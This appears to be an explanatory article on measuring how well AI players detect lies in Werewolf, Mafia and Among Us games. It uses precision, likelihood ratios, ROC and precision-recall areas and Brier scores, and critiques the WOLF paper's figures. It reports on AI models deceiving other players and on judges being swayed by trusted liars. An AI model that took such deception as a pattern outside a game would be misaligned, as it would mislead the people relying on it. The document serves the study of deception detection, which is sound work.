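| Seer | 75.1% | 80.0% | 1.07 | 50.9% | 38.3% | 1.33 |
| Doctor | 76.5% | 78.7% | 1.03 | 57.4% | 50.5% | 1.14 |
| All | 71.8% | 76.7% | 1.07 | 57.2% | 44.1% | 1.30 |

Recall in the Doctor and Werewolf rows is within a point, and so is the false alarm rate, so the flags are about equally informative in both. Precision is still 12 points higher in the Doctor row because lies are more common there. Precision is nearly the same in the Seer and Villager rows, but only because the Seer row's higher base rate of lies offsets its less informative flags.

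Between the Villager and Werewolf rows, both things differ. The odds that a flagged statement is a lie are 4.44 in the Villager row (231 lies to 52 truths) and 1.99 in the Werewolf row (157 to 79), so they are 2.24 times as high. By Bayes' rule, that factor is the product of two others:

- The base-rate odds are 2.67 and 1.73, which contributes a factor of 1.54.
- The likelihood ratios are 1.66 and 1.15, which contributes a factor of 1.45.

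Because the factors multiply, we use logarithms to calculate each one's share of the gap. The logarithm of 1.54 is 54% of the logarithm of 2.24, so a little over half of the gap comes from the base rate and the rest from how well the flags separate lies from truths.

In percentage points, the same split depends on which change is made first. Giving the Werewolf row the Villager row's base rate raises its precision from 66.5% to 75.4%, which is 8.9 of the 15.1 points. If the Werewolf row is given the Villager row's likelihood ratio first, the base rate accounts for only 7.4 points. Odds avoid this problem, which is the main reason to use them here.

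A judge can usually raise its likelihood ratio by flagging only the most suspicious statements, so the ratio doesn't measure discrimination alone. But a stricter threshold doesn't seem to explain the difference between these two rows, because it would have lowered both recall and the false alarm rate in the Villager row. That row's false alarm rate is lower (36.6% versus 50.6%), but its recall is slightly higher (60.9% versus 58.1%).

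The 54% is a rough estimate. If every judgement were independent, the 95% intervals would run from about 1.1 to 1.9 for the factor of 1.45 and from about 1.2 to 2.0 for the base-rate factor of 1.54. The real uncertainty is larger, because several players judge the same statement and hear the same debate.

### The same players where lies are rarer

Agarwal and colleagues report that Werewolves deceive in 31% of their turns. Suppose 31% of the statements the players judged were lies, and their recall and false alarm rate stayed the same. Of every 1,000 statements, 310 would be lies, and the players would flag 177 of them along with 304 truths, giving a precision of 37%.

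At a base rate of 5%, the players would flag 29 lies and 419 truths, for a precision of 6%. A judge would need a likelihood ratio above 19 for most of its accusations to be correct at that rate, and the players' ratio is 1.30.

Lift, by contrast, rises as lies become rarer, from 1.07 in the games to 1.19 at a 31% base rate and 1.28 at 5%. It approaches the likelihood ratio of 1.30 as the base rate nears zero.

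Like the Park-Levine model, this calculation assumes that both rates stay the same as the share of lies changes. Agarwal and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, because the share of players who flag a statement rises from 35% in early rounds to 47% in late ones. Players therefore change how readily they accuse even within a single game. A player who had heard few lies might well flag statements less often, which would lower both rates.

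### How many of the statements were lies?

All of these results depend on the base rate of 71.8%, which the rest of the WOLF paper doesn't support well. Agarwal and colleagues call deception rare but also put self-labelled deception at 69.4%. The 31% figure applies only to Werewolves, who have the most to hide. In a table of statements by type of deception, 284 of 710 (40%) are deceptive.

Some of these figures could be compatible, because some count statements and others count judgements. A statement heard by six players produces six judgements, while one made near the end of a game, when fewer players survive, may produce only two or three. Lies could therefore be 40% of statements but receive a larger share of judgements. For that share to reach 71.8%, though, the average lie would need nearly four times as many listeners as the average truth, which isn't plausible.

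The totals don't settle it either. The workshop listing gives 7,230 statements and the paper gives 7,320, which looks like two swapped digits. The table of types covers about a tenth of those statements. There are 1,711 judgements, fewer than one for every four statements, although all the other players were supposed to judge each statement. The tables must cover different subsets of the games, and the way those subsets were selected may explain why lies are so common in one table.

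The table of types and the counts by role conflict more seriously over whether the players can detect lies at all. In the table of types, players flagged 51.4% of honest statements and, averaged over the four kinds of deception, 47.7% of deceptive ones. This makes the flags slightly worse than random, with a likelihood ratio of 0.93, whereas the counts by role give 1.30. Agarwal and colleagues also write that players often miss omissions and flag fabrications more, but in their own figures players flagged 57.5% of omissions and only 40.1% of fabrications.

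It is also unclear whether the rows of the role table are the roles of the speakers or of the judges. In the abstract, Agarwal and colleagues write that precision is higher for detecting Werewolves, with more false positives against Villagers, but the table lists precision as 67% for Werewolves and 82% for Villagers. If the rows are the speakers' roles, the abstract is wrong. If they are the judges' roles, the table doesn't contradict the abstract, because it doesn't show which speakers the players judged well.

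The table's heading refers to observers, which favours the second interpretation. The base rates also favour it. A Villager, Seer or Doctor listens to two Werewolves, but a Werewolf listens only to its partner. If Werewolves lie more than the others, Werewolf judges should hear the fewest lies, and the Werewolf row does have the lowest base rate. If the rows were speakers, Villagers would have labelled more of their own statements deceptive than Werewolves did, which would be odd in this game.

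The row sizes don't fit as well. There are four Villagers and one Seer, so if everybody judged every statement, Villagers would make about four times as many judgements as the Seer, but the counts are 521 and 377. The split of the gap in precision is valid under both interpretations, but it describes either how well Villagers and Werewolves judge others or how well others judge them, depending on the interpretation.

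Agarwal and colleagues have released their code, prompts and logs, so others can recount the figures. Until someone does, WOLF is a good example of how to analyse precision but weak evidence about how well AI players catch lies. In both sets of figures, the players' flags are not far from chance.

### Detection by role in later games

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adapted the WOLF code and reported results by the speaker's role. Each game has ten players: six Villagers, a Doctor, two Werewolves and a Jester, who wins only by being voted out. One model plays every role in a game. The three models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, are all at least a year old.

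In the games with GPT-4.1, Villagers never labelled their own statements deceptive, while Werewolves labelled 99% to 100% of theirs deceptive. Players flagged 8% to 9% of Villagers' statements and 82% to 86% of Werewolves' statements. Every flag on a Villager is therefore wrong and almost every flag on a Werewolf is right, so precision is 0% for Villagers and about 100% for Werewolves. A judge that flagged at random would have the same precision in each group. In the odds form, the Villagers' base-rate odds are zero, and multiplying zero by any number still gives zero.

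F1 is no better than precision for comparing the groups. On Villagers' statements, GPT-4.1's players are right 90.4% of the time but have an F1 of 0, because there are no lies to catch. On Werewolves' statements, they are right 80.9% of the time but have an F1 of 0.89. Mittal recommends accuracy over F1 for the Villagers, which is reasonable, although a player who trusted everybody would have an accuracy of 100% on their statements.

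Combining the two groups makes precision meaningful again. By Mittal's figures, GPT-4.1's players made about 1,130 correct flags on Werewolves and 360 false ones on Villagers, a precision of about 76%. That is almost the same as the 76.7% in WOLF, but only 27% of the GPT-4.1 players' judgements concerned lies. Their likelihood ratio is about 8.4, compared with 1.30 in WOLF, so their flags are much stronger evidence of a lie despite the similar precision.

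However, players can do this without assessing individual statements. When Werewolves label everything they say deceptive and Villagers nothing, a player who has worked out that somebody is a Werewolf can flag everything that player says. The Doctor is a better test of lie detection, because Doctors sometimes hide their role and otherwise speak honestly. DeepSeek-V3.1's Doctors labelled about 43% of their own statements deceptive. Given that share, the players' accuracy of 66.7% and F1 of 0.66 on the Doctors' statements imply a recall of about 75% and a false alarm rate of about 40%. The likelihood ratio is therefore just under 2, compared with about 5 for the same model's Werewolves and Villagers. So a good part of the players' apparent skill comes from identifying which side a speaker is on.

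In the Werewolf data from *Telling FIBS* (2026), each statement has one label for the speaker's side and another for whether an AI judge found a falsehood in it. Each of the four combinations has 1,673 statements, so half the statements from the Werewolves' side are truthful. A lie detector that identified every player's side perfectly and flagged everything from the Werewolves' side would therefore have a recall of 50% and a false alarm rate of 50%, no better than chance. The equal counts are a design choice, so they don't measure how often either side lies. The false statements from the honest side come from replayed townspeople instructed to assert something untrue, so they aren't spontaneous lies.

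False alarms also depend on what the other players say. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 40 open-weight models of up to 120 billion parameters follow recorded Werewolf games from a village-side player's point of view. Each model rated its suspicion of another player from −3 to +3, then reported how much an accusation changed that rating. A direct accusation raised suspicion of the accused by 0.98 on average when it came from the village side and by 0.74 when it came from the Werewolves' side. If the model already trusted the accuser, the accuser's real side made almost no difference (0.94 and 0.96). A trusted Werewolf can therefore raise the false alarm rate for whichever Villager it accuses, and groups of honest players may have different false alarm rates for reasons unrelated to how they talk.

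Groups are easier to compare when the number of accusations is fixed. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) gave GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, transcripts of Mafia, the same kind of game as Werewolf, and asked it to name the two mafia members. It named at least one correctly in 52.3% of transcripts from games between AI players and 58.6% of those from games between people. Kao and colleagues conclude that the AI players deceived better.

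In their figures, averaging the share of transcripts with at least one correct name and the share with two gives precision, the share of names that are right. It is 30.2% for the AI games and 35.6% for the human ones. Random guessing would get 20.0% and 21.5%. The human rate is slightly higher because those games had fewer players on average. Dividing precision by these chance rates gives lifts of 1.51 and 1.66, so a small difference remains after correcting for base rates. That difference rests on 35 AI games and 28 human ones, cut off at successive days to make more transcripts. The AI players also wrote about 110 words per message and the people about 6, so the detector's inputs weren't comparable.

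Win rates can be calculated without labels or flags, but they reflected detection better than deception in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026). The paper tested 21 models in more than 8,700 games of *Among Us*, where crewmates try to find the impostors among them. For crewmates, ratings based on wins had a correlation of 0.81 with success at detecting impostors. For impostors, the correlation between rating and success at deceiving others was only 0.22.

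## Suspicion scores as rankings: ROC and precision-recall curves

The players in WOLF give each statement a suspicion score as well as a flag. Agarwal and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) between 0.55 and 0.58 for all four roles, not far above the 0.5 that random scores would get. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is between 0.75 and 0.77. They interpret the AUROC as weak discrimination, but take the AUPRC as confirmation that a suitable threshold could still turn the scores into "usable signals".

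Both results are close to chance. Random scores get an AUROC of 0.5 on any set of statements, but their AUPRC equals the base rate of lies, which was about 70% in these games.

### Building both curves from ten statements

Both areas depend only on how a judge's scores rank the statements, not on the scores themselves. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) illustrates this with a cancer model. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would make even patients at extremely high risk look safe, but neither area would change.

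Suppose a judge scores ten statements, three of which are lies. From most to least suspicious, they are a lie, a truth, a lie, two truths, a lie and four more truths. Lowering the threshold past one statement at a time gives the rates below. (The last column is for a second version of the list, with ten copies of each truth.)

| Last statement flagged | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision | Precision with ten copies of each truth |
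|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lie | 33% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Truth | 33% | 14% | 50% | 9% |
| 3. Lie | 67% | 14% | 67% | 17% |
| 4. Truth | 67% | 29% | 50% | 9% |
| 5. Truth | 67% | 43% | 40% | 6% |
| 6. Lie | 100% | 43% | 50% | 9% |
| 7. Truth | 100% | 57% | 43% | 7% |
| 8. Truth | 100% | 71% | 38% | 6% |
| 9. Truth | 100% | 86% | 33% | 5% |
| 10. Truth | 100% | 100% | 30% | 4% |

The ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal detection theory. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the judge flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Each lie flagged moves the curve up by a third, and each truth flagged moves it right by a seventh. Random scores follow the diagonal on average.

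To find the area, we can treat each truth as a column one seventh wide, whose height is the recall when the judge flags that truth. The heights are 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and four 1s, so the area is 17/21, or about 0.81.

Counting pairs gives the same answer. Three lies and seven truths make 21 pairs of one lie and one truth. The top lie scores above all seven truths, the next lie above six and the last above four, so the judge ranks 17 of the 21 pairs correctly. AUROC is therefore the chance that a random lie scores above a random truth, with a tie counting as half.

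The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, so a good curve stays near the top right. Precision drops each time the judge flags a truth and recovers each time it flags a lie, which gives the curve a sawtooth shape. The usual estimate of the area under it is *average precision*, the mean of the precisions at the ranks where the lies occur. Here it is (1 + 2/3 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.72, compared with about 0.30 for random scores.

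### The same judge with ten times as many truths

Now suppose each truth appears ten times, with the same score each time. The set now has 70 truths and 3 lies. Recall and the false alarm rate don't change, so the ROC curve stays the same. The judge orders 170 of 210 pairs correctly, and AUROC is still 0.81.

Average precision falls to 0.42, because 10 truths now score above the second lie and 30 above the third. The base rate falls from 0.30 to 0.04. Dividing average precision by the base rate makes the judge look four times better, because the ratio rises from 2.4 to about 10. Subtracting the base rate makes the judge look slightly worse. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tried both corrections on simulated classifiers, along with a third that rescales the area between chance and 1. None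 of them removed the effect of the base rate, because its size depends on the classifier. AUPRCs from two data sets therefore can't be compared unless the data sets have the same base rate.

This dependence also explains the WOLF figures. With the equal-width bell curves of signal detection theory, an AUROC of 0.56 corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of 0.21, about the same as Gemini's in the short interrogation. At WOLF's base rate of 71.8%, scores with that sensitivity would have an AUPRC of about 0.76, the value Agarwal and colleagues report. The AUPRC therefore adds no information beyond the AUROC and the base rate. If 5% of statements were lies, the same scores would have an AUPRC of about 0.06.

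The exact chance level for each role depends on which judgements went into the calculation. In the WOLF paper, it could be either the share of lies among the judgements behind the precision figures or the share of lies among the speakers' statements.

| Role | AUROC | AUPRC | Lies among judgements | Lies among statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 0.55 | 0.75 | 72.7% | 71.3% |
| Werewolf | 0.56 | 0.75 | 63.4% | 75.7% |
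| Seer | 0.58 | 0.77 | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| Doctor | 0.57 | 0.76 | 76.5% | 69.2% |

Based on judgements, the Werewolf row is 0.12 above chance and the Doctor row is slightly below it. Based on statements, the Doctor row is 0.07 above chance and the Werewolf row is slightly below it. We therefore can't tell from the AUPRC figures which role the scores work best for. The AUROC figures, which have the same chance level in every row, hardly differ between rows.

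The scores don't seem to separate lies from truths any better than the flags do. A judge that gives only flags has an ROC curve with one point between the two corners, and the area under the lines through that point equals the judge's balanced accuracy, which is 0.565 for all the WOLF flags together. In the Villager row, the flags do better (0.62) than the scores (0.55). This is possible because players record the two separately, but it is odd and may be another sign that WOLF's tables cover different judgements.

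Agarwal and colleagues chose AUPRC because they expected deception to be rare. This is a common reason, but researchers disagree about whether it is a good one.

### The argument for precision-recall curves

Davis and Goadrich (2006) argue in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that ROC curves can make performance look too good when one class is much larger than the other. With thousands of truths, many more false alarms barely raise a judge's false alarm rate. Precision drops sharply, because it compares false alarms with caught lies.

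They also prove that, on a given data set, each point on the ROC curve corresponds to a point on the precision-recall curve, as long as recall isn't zero. If one judge's ROC curve is never below another's, the same holds for their precision-recall curves. But if the curves cross, the judge with the larger area under one type of curve can have the smaller area under the other. In an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one ranking has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, because it puts over half the positives near the top. The other has a higher AUROC (0.875) but an AUPRC of only 0.038. Someone with time to check a few dozen cases would much prefer the first ranking, despite its lower AUROC.

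The disagreement also occurs on real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, tested five programs that search for the genes of small RNA molecules. One test set had 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the best AUROC (0.886, against 0.772 for MiRFinder), but MiRFinder had about twice RNAmicro's AUPRC (0.106 against 0.054). Both AUPRCs were well above the chance level of 0.008.

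In their simulations, Saito and Rehmsmeier gave a classifier 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At one threshold, it found 500 positives in each set and raised 160 false alarms on the balanced set and 1,600 on the imbalanced one. Precision fell from about 76% to 24%, but the point on the ROC plot stayed the same. They conclude that ROC plots fail to show the poorer performance on the imbalanced set.

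Richardson and colleagues instead interpret the same result to mean that the classifier is equally good in both cases, and that the ROC curve correctly shows this. Anyone who knows the base rate can calculate the precision at any point on the curve, for example with the odds form of Bayes' rule, but many readers won't do the calculation.

AUROC can still be too optimistic on some test sets. Richardson and colleagues show that it stays constant only if the added negatives resemble the ones already there. Suppose the 63 extra truths in the ten-statement example weren't copies but obviously honest remarks that scored below everything else. AUROC would rise from 0.81 to 0.98, while average precision would stay at 0.72. The base rate is 4% whether the extra truths are copies or obviously honest remarks, so the rise comes from the easier truths, not the imbalance. A developer who adds small talk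 to a test set can therefore get an excellent AUROC without improving the judge.

### How each area weighs a mistake

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, set out to refute the claim that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They start by writing the two areas in a similar form. Suppose we set the threshold at the score of each lie in turn and note the false alarm rate and the share of all statements flagged. With *b* as the base rate,

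AUROC = 1 − average of (false alarm rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *b*) × average of (false alarm rate / share flagged)

Both averages are over the lies. In the ten-statement example, the false alarm rates at the three lies are 0, 1/7 and 3/7. Their average is 4/21, and subtracting it from 1 gives the AUROC, 17/21. The shares of statements flagged at the same three points are 10%, 30% and 60%. Dividing each false alarm rate by its share gives 0, 0.476 and 0.714, which average 0.397. Multiplying that average by 0.7, the share of statements that are truths, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the average precision, 0.72.

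The only other difference between the formulas is the factor 1 − *b*, which is the same for every judge on a given data set. So only the division by the share flagged can make the formulas rank judges differently on that set. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it gives false alarms there more weight.

McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a truth ranked directly above a lie. The example has two mistakes, one at ranks 2 and 3 and another at ranks 5 and 6. Fixing either one by swapping the truth and the lie puts one more of the 21 lie-truth pairs in the right order and raises AUROC by 0.048. But fixing the higher mistake raises average precision by 0.111, while fixing the lower one raises it by only 0.033.

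They state as a theorem that correcting a mistake higher in the ranking always improves AUPRC more. For average precision on a finite list, this is a strong tendency with exceptions. Moving the *k*-th lie up one place from rank *r* raises the precision at that lie by *k* / (*r* × (*r* − 1)), so the gain is larger near the top but also grows with the number of lies found so far. On a list of four truths, two lies, a truth and a lie, in that order, correcting the lower mistake helps slightly more.

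On this account, the choice between the areas depends on which mistakes matter most, however rare the lies are. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms do serious harm and people will act only on the highest-scoring cases, as when a drug company picks a few molecules for expensive tests. They recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, and for screening where missing a case is the worst outcome. Their reasoning only weakly supports AUROC for screening, because a screener cares most about the lies with the lowest scores, and AUROC gives these the same weight as other lies, while AUPRC gives them less.

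*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* states that AUPRC tends to be lower than AUROC under imbalance because it measures something different, not because AUROC overestimates performance. It also warns against using imbalance as a proxy for the harm errors cause.

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim they reject. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most commonly cited paper was by Davis and Goadrich, who recommend looking at the precision-recall curve when classes are uneven but don't say that the area under it is the better summary.

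Rankings with the same AUROC can still differ greatly at the top, as Saito and Rehmsmeier observed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 statements are lies. If 20 truths score above all ten lies, AUROC is 0.98 and average precision is 0.21. If a better judge scores only 2 truths above the lies, AUROC rises only to 0.998, but average precision rises to 0.68. A person who reads the twelve most suspicious statements would find no lies with the first judge and all ten with the better one. Average precision is the better guide for that person because they read only the top of the list.

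Recent papers still give imbalance as the reason. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) says that AUROC can be deceptive under severe imbalance and that precision-recall curves are often more informative. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the same view, and adds that a large improvement on the rare class may barely change AUROC. This last claim holds when AUROC is already near 1, as for the two judges above, but not in general. In the ten-statement example, moving the lowest of the three lies to the top would raise AUROC from 0.81 to 0.95, whether there were 7 truths or 70.

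A third option is to cap false alarms. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the areas under both curves for its purpose and builds a measure from the recall a classifier can reach while keeping the share of its flags that are wrong below a set limit. This suits a team that knows what share of its accusations can acceptably be wrong, which neither area takes into account.

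### Roles that lie at different rates

If some groups lie more than others, statements from the groups that lie most tend to get the highest scores. AUPRC gives extra weight to the top of the list, so correcting the ranking within those groups raises it the most.

Suppose a judge ranks the 20 statements in a game from most to least suspicious. Werewolves made the first six, all lies except the second. Villagers made the next fourteen, all truths except the sixth. In each group, the judge has ranked a truth just above a lie. Swapping either pair raises AUROC by 0.012. Swapping the Werewolf pair raises average precision by 0.056, but swapping the Villager pair raises it by only 0.008. A developer who picks the version of the judge with the highest AUPRC will therefore tend to get one that is better on Werewolves and no better on Villagers.

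McDermott and colleagues prove a limiting case of this. If the scores are perfectly calibrated for one group and that group's base rate approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC the most will almost certainly be within the other group. They also simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly shuffled the scores a little, and kept the best of 15 shuffles. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC made it worse in the 1% group. Each group had only 100 cases, so the 1% group had about one positive, and the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

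Their tests on four real data sets, with groups divided by sex and by race, gave mixed results where the groups had similar base rates. The bias towards the group with more positives grew as the gap between base rates widened, with a rank correlation of 0.905. In WOLF the gap between the Villager and Werewolf rows is small, so it should matter little which curve's area is used there.

In a game this bias may be harmless, because the village mostly wants to catch Werewolves. It is harder to accept if the groups are job applicants from different backgrounds. The developer would then have had little incentive to reduce the judge's errors about honest applicants from the group that rarely lies.

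A judge can still get a high AUROC just by knowing each speaker's role. In the invented game, 66 of the 84 lie-truth pairs compare a Werewolf's statement with a Villager's. A judge that gave every Werewolf statement 0.9 and every Villager statement 0.1 would have an AUROC of 0.88 without assessing any statement. Mittal's Werewolf games with GPT-4.1 are an extreme case of this. Calculating AUROC separately for each role shows whether a judge can tell a player's lies from the same player's truths, provided that the role has enough of both.

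### The floor, the positive class and joining the points

A low AUPRC is also impossible when lies are common. Even the worst ranking, with every truth above every lie, has some precision once the judge starts flagging lies. Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, point out that this leaves a region at the lower right of the plot that no curve can enter, and that its size depends on the base rate. For a large data set, the lowest possible area is

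lowest AUPRC = 1 + (1 − *b*) × ln(1 − *b*) / *b*

At WOLF's base rate, this minimum is 0.50, which is what a perfectly reversed judge would score. A random judge would score 0.72 and a perfect one 1. At a base rate of 5%, the minimum is 0.03. The lowest possible AUROC is 0 at any base rate.

AUPRC also changes with the choice of positive class. In the ten-statement example, we can treat truths as the positive class and rank the statements from least to most suspicious. The judge still orders 17 of 21 pairs correctly, so AUROC stays at 0.81, but average precision rises from 0.72 to 0.92. For WOLF, the bell-curve calculation gives an AUPRC of about 0.33 with "truthful" as the positive class, compared with 0.76 with "lie". As with precision, researchers need to state which class is positive.

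Software can also introduce errors by joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives. A strict threshold catches 5 of them with 5 false alarms, for a precision of 50%, and a looser one catches 10 with 30 false alarms, for a precision of 25%. Between these thresholds, each additional positive caught adds five false alarms, so catching 8 means 20 false alarms and a precision of 28.6%. A straight line would give 35%.

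When there are few points, joining them with straight lines can greatly overstate the area under a precision-recall curve. On a data set with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, Davis and Goadrich start from a single point with perfect precision and a recall of 2%. Straight lines give an area of 0.50, while the correct method gives 0.031. ROC curves don't have this problem, because a judge can reach any point on the line between two thresholds by choosing between them at random. Average precision also avoids it, because it doesn't join the points.

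Average precision needs a rule for ties, which are likely when a language model gives round numbers as scores. If all ten statements in the example had the same score and the data file listed the lies first, a program that ranked them in file order would report an average precision of 1. Under the standard convention, which *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) follows, the AUPRC equals the base rate when all scores are identical, so here it would be 0.3.

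### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull object to the area under the precision-recall curve for another reason. It is an ordinary average of precisions, whereas F1 is a harmonic mean. They show that the area can therefore favour a model with a lower expected F1. Their remedy is to rescale both axes:

precision gain = (precision − *b*) / ((1 − *b*) × precision)

recall gain = (recall − *b*) / ((1 − *b*) × recall)

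Each gain is 0 when the original measure, precision or recall, equals the base rate and 1 when that measure is perfect. A judge that flags everything has a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1, so it is always in the lower right corner. Straight lines between points are valid on this plot, and the area under the curve is directly related to expected F1.

Precision gain simplifies to 1 − (false alarm rate / recall), which is 1 minus the inverse of a flag's likelihood ratio. The invented judge, with a likelihood ratio of 8, has a precision gain of 0.875 whether lies make up 5% or 50% of statements, although its precision differs greatly between the two cases. The flags in WOLF have a precision gain of 0.23.

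However, the WOLF players don't appear on the plot. Their recall is below the base rate, so their recall gain is negative. Flach and Kull leave out negative gains because any judge whose precision or recall is below the base rate has a lower F1 than one that flags everything.

The new curve has a fixed baseline, but it still depends on the base rate. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* covers how both gains vary with the ratio of positives to negatives. In the ten-statement example, replacing each truth with ten copies leaves the precision gain at each lie unchanged but raises the recall gain for the top lie from 0.14 to 0.91. The area under the new curve rises from 0.68 to 0.97, while average precision falls from 0.72 to 0.42. The area rises because flagging everything becomes a much weaker strategy as lies get rarer, so the same judge beats it by more. The area is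 useful for choosing a judge by F1 on one data set, but not for comparing judges tested at different base rates.

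## Suspicion scores as probabilities: the Brier score and calibration

ROC and precision-recall curves show how well a judge's scores rank statements, but not how well the scores are calibrated. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, treats each suspicion score as a probability and averages its squared error:

Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each suspicion score and the outcome, which is 1 for a lie and 0 for a truth. It ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A lie scored 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01, while a truth scored 0.9 has a squared error of 0.81. A judge that always answers 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25, however many of the statements are lies.

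### Why an honest probability scores best

Suppose a statement has a chance *q* of being a lie and the judge reports *p*. The expected score is

*q* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*) × *p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q* × (1 − *q*)

The judge has no control over the last term, and the term before it is zero only if *p* = *q*. So a judge gets its best average score only by reporting the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*.

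Some natural alternatives to the Brier score are not proper. If we averaged the absolute difference between score and outcome instead of the squared difference, a judge facing a 70% chance of a lie would expect an error of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the judge would do better by exaggerating.

The formula also shows that even a perfect forecaster rarely gets a Brier score of 0. If the chance of a lie is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, suggests treating a score of exactly 0 as a possible sign of error, because the model must have given a probability of 0 or 1 every time and never been wrong.

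### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 Allan Murphy, also working on weather forecasts, split the Brier score into three parts. To derive the split, we group the statements by score. If *o* is the observed share of lies in a group with score *p*, the same algebra as before gives an average squared error of (*p* − *o*)² + *o* × (1 − *o*).

Now we average over all the groups, weighting each by its number of statements. If every group had the same share of lies as the whole set, *b*, the term *o* × (1 − *o*) would average *b* × (1 − *b*). The more the groups differ, the smaller that average gets, and it falls by exactly the average of (*o* − *b*)². Therefore

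Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average of (*p* − *o*)². It measures calibration error, so low reliability is good, despite the name.
- Resolution is the average of (*o* − *b*)². It is high if the share of lies differs a lot between groups.
- Uncertainty is *b* × (1 − *b*), the score of a judge that always answers with the base rate.

Here is an invented set of 100 statements, 70 of them lies, from a judge that uses only three scores.

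| Score | Statements | Lies | Share of lies | (*p* − *o*)² | (*o* − *b*)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 80% | 0 | 0.01 |

Averaging the last two columns, weighted by the number of statements, gives a reliability of 0.034 and a resolution of 0.012. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the Brier score is 0.034 − 0.012 + 0.21 = 0.232.

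This judge's scores are informative, since lies become more common as the scores rise. It still does worse than a judge that answers 0.7 to everything, which gets a Brier score of 0.21. Recalibrating the judge means replacing each score with the share of lies observed at that score, so 0.2 becomes 0.5 and 0.5 becomes 0.7. This reduces reliability to zero and the Brier score to 0.198. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) credits Siegert with this way of reading Murphy's terms: reliability is how much recalibration would lower a judge's score, and resolution is how much lower the recalibrated judge's score would be than that of the constant answer.

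Resolution is close to discrimination, but it doesn't depend on whether lies or truths get the higher scores. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that scores every lie 0 and every truth 1. This judge has the highest possible resolution but a reliability of 1, the worst possible.

Most judges give many different scores, so researchers have to group similar scores into bins, and the estimates of reliability and resolution depend on the bins. If each bin holds only a few statements, chance differences between bins inflate both estimates. A newer method called CORP sets the bins automatically by merging neighbouring scores until the share of lies never falls as the scores rise.

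### The Brier scores in WOLF

Agarwal and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.26 to 0.29 for the Werewolf players' suspicion scores. Players in all four roles would have done better by answering 0.5 every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25.

A *skill score* makes the comparison with the base rate explicit:

skill score = 1 − Brier score / (*b* × (1 − *b*)) = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

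A perfect judge gets a Brier skill score of 1, and one that always answers with the base rate gets 0. A judge's score is negative if its calibration error is larger than its resolution. WOLF's tables can be used to calculate two base rates for each role, one from judgements and one from statements.

| Role | Brier score | Always answering the base rate (judgements) | Skill score (judgements) | Skill score (statements) |
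|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 0.29 | 0.198 | −0.46 | −0.42 |
| Werewolf | 0.28 | 0.232 | −0.21 | −0.52 |
| Seer | 0.28 | 0.187 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Doctor | 0.26 | 0.180 | −0.45 | −0.22 |

A Brier score above 0.25 means negative skill at any base rate, because *b* × (1 − *b*) is never more than 0.25, though the size of the shortfall depends on the base rate. Hoessly points out that chance alone can push a reasonable forecast above that threshold in a small sample. In his simulations with 300 cases, though, chance typically moved the score by no more than about 0.02 either way, and most of the gaps here are several times that.

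Agarwal and colleagues describe the suspicion scores as "predictive but underconfident". The Brier score can't show underconfidence by itself, because squaring removes the direction of each error. Average suspicion is better evidence. Over the 324 statements in their table of roles, it was 52%, while the speakers labelled 73% of them deceptive. That supports "underconfident", at least in the sense that the players suspected too little. In their table of deception types, however, average suspicion was 57% and only 40% of the statements were deceptive, so the players suspected too much there.

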